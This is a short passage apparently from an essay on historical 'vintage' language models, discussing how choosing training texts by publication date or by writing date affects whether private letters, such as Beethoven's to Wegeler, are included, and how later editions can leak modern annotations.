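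Poibeau's doubt is strongest where writing hides what the writer wanted. It is weaker for private letters, in which people sometimes explain themselves, but a cutoff can exclude these letters. Developers of English vintage models select books by year of publication, so the training data for a model with a cutoff of 1801 would leave out Beethoven's private letter to Wegeler, in which he explained why he avoided company. Liu selected texts by when they were written, which would include the letter. But the letter would have to come from a later edition, and later editions brought twentieth-century notes into Liu's Chinese texts.
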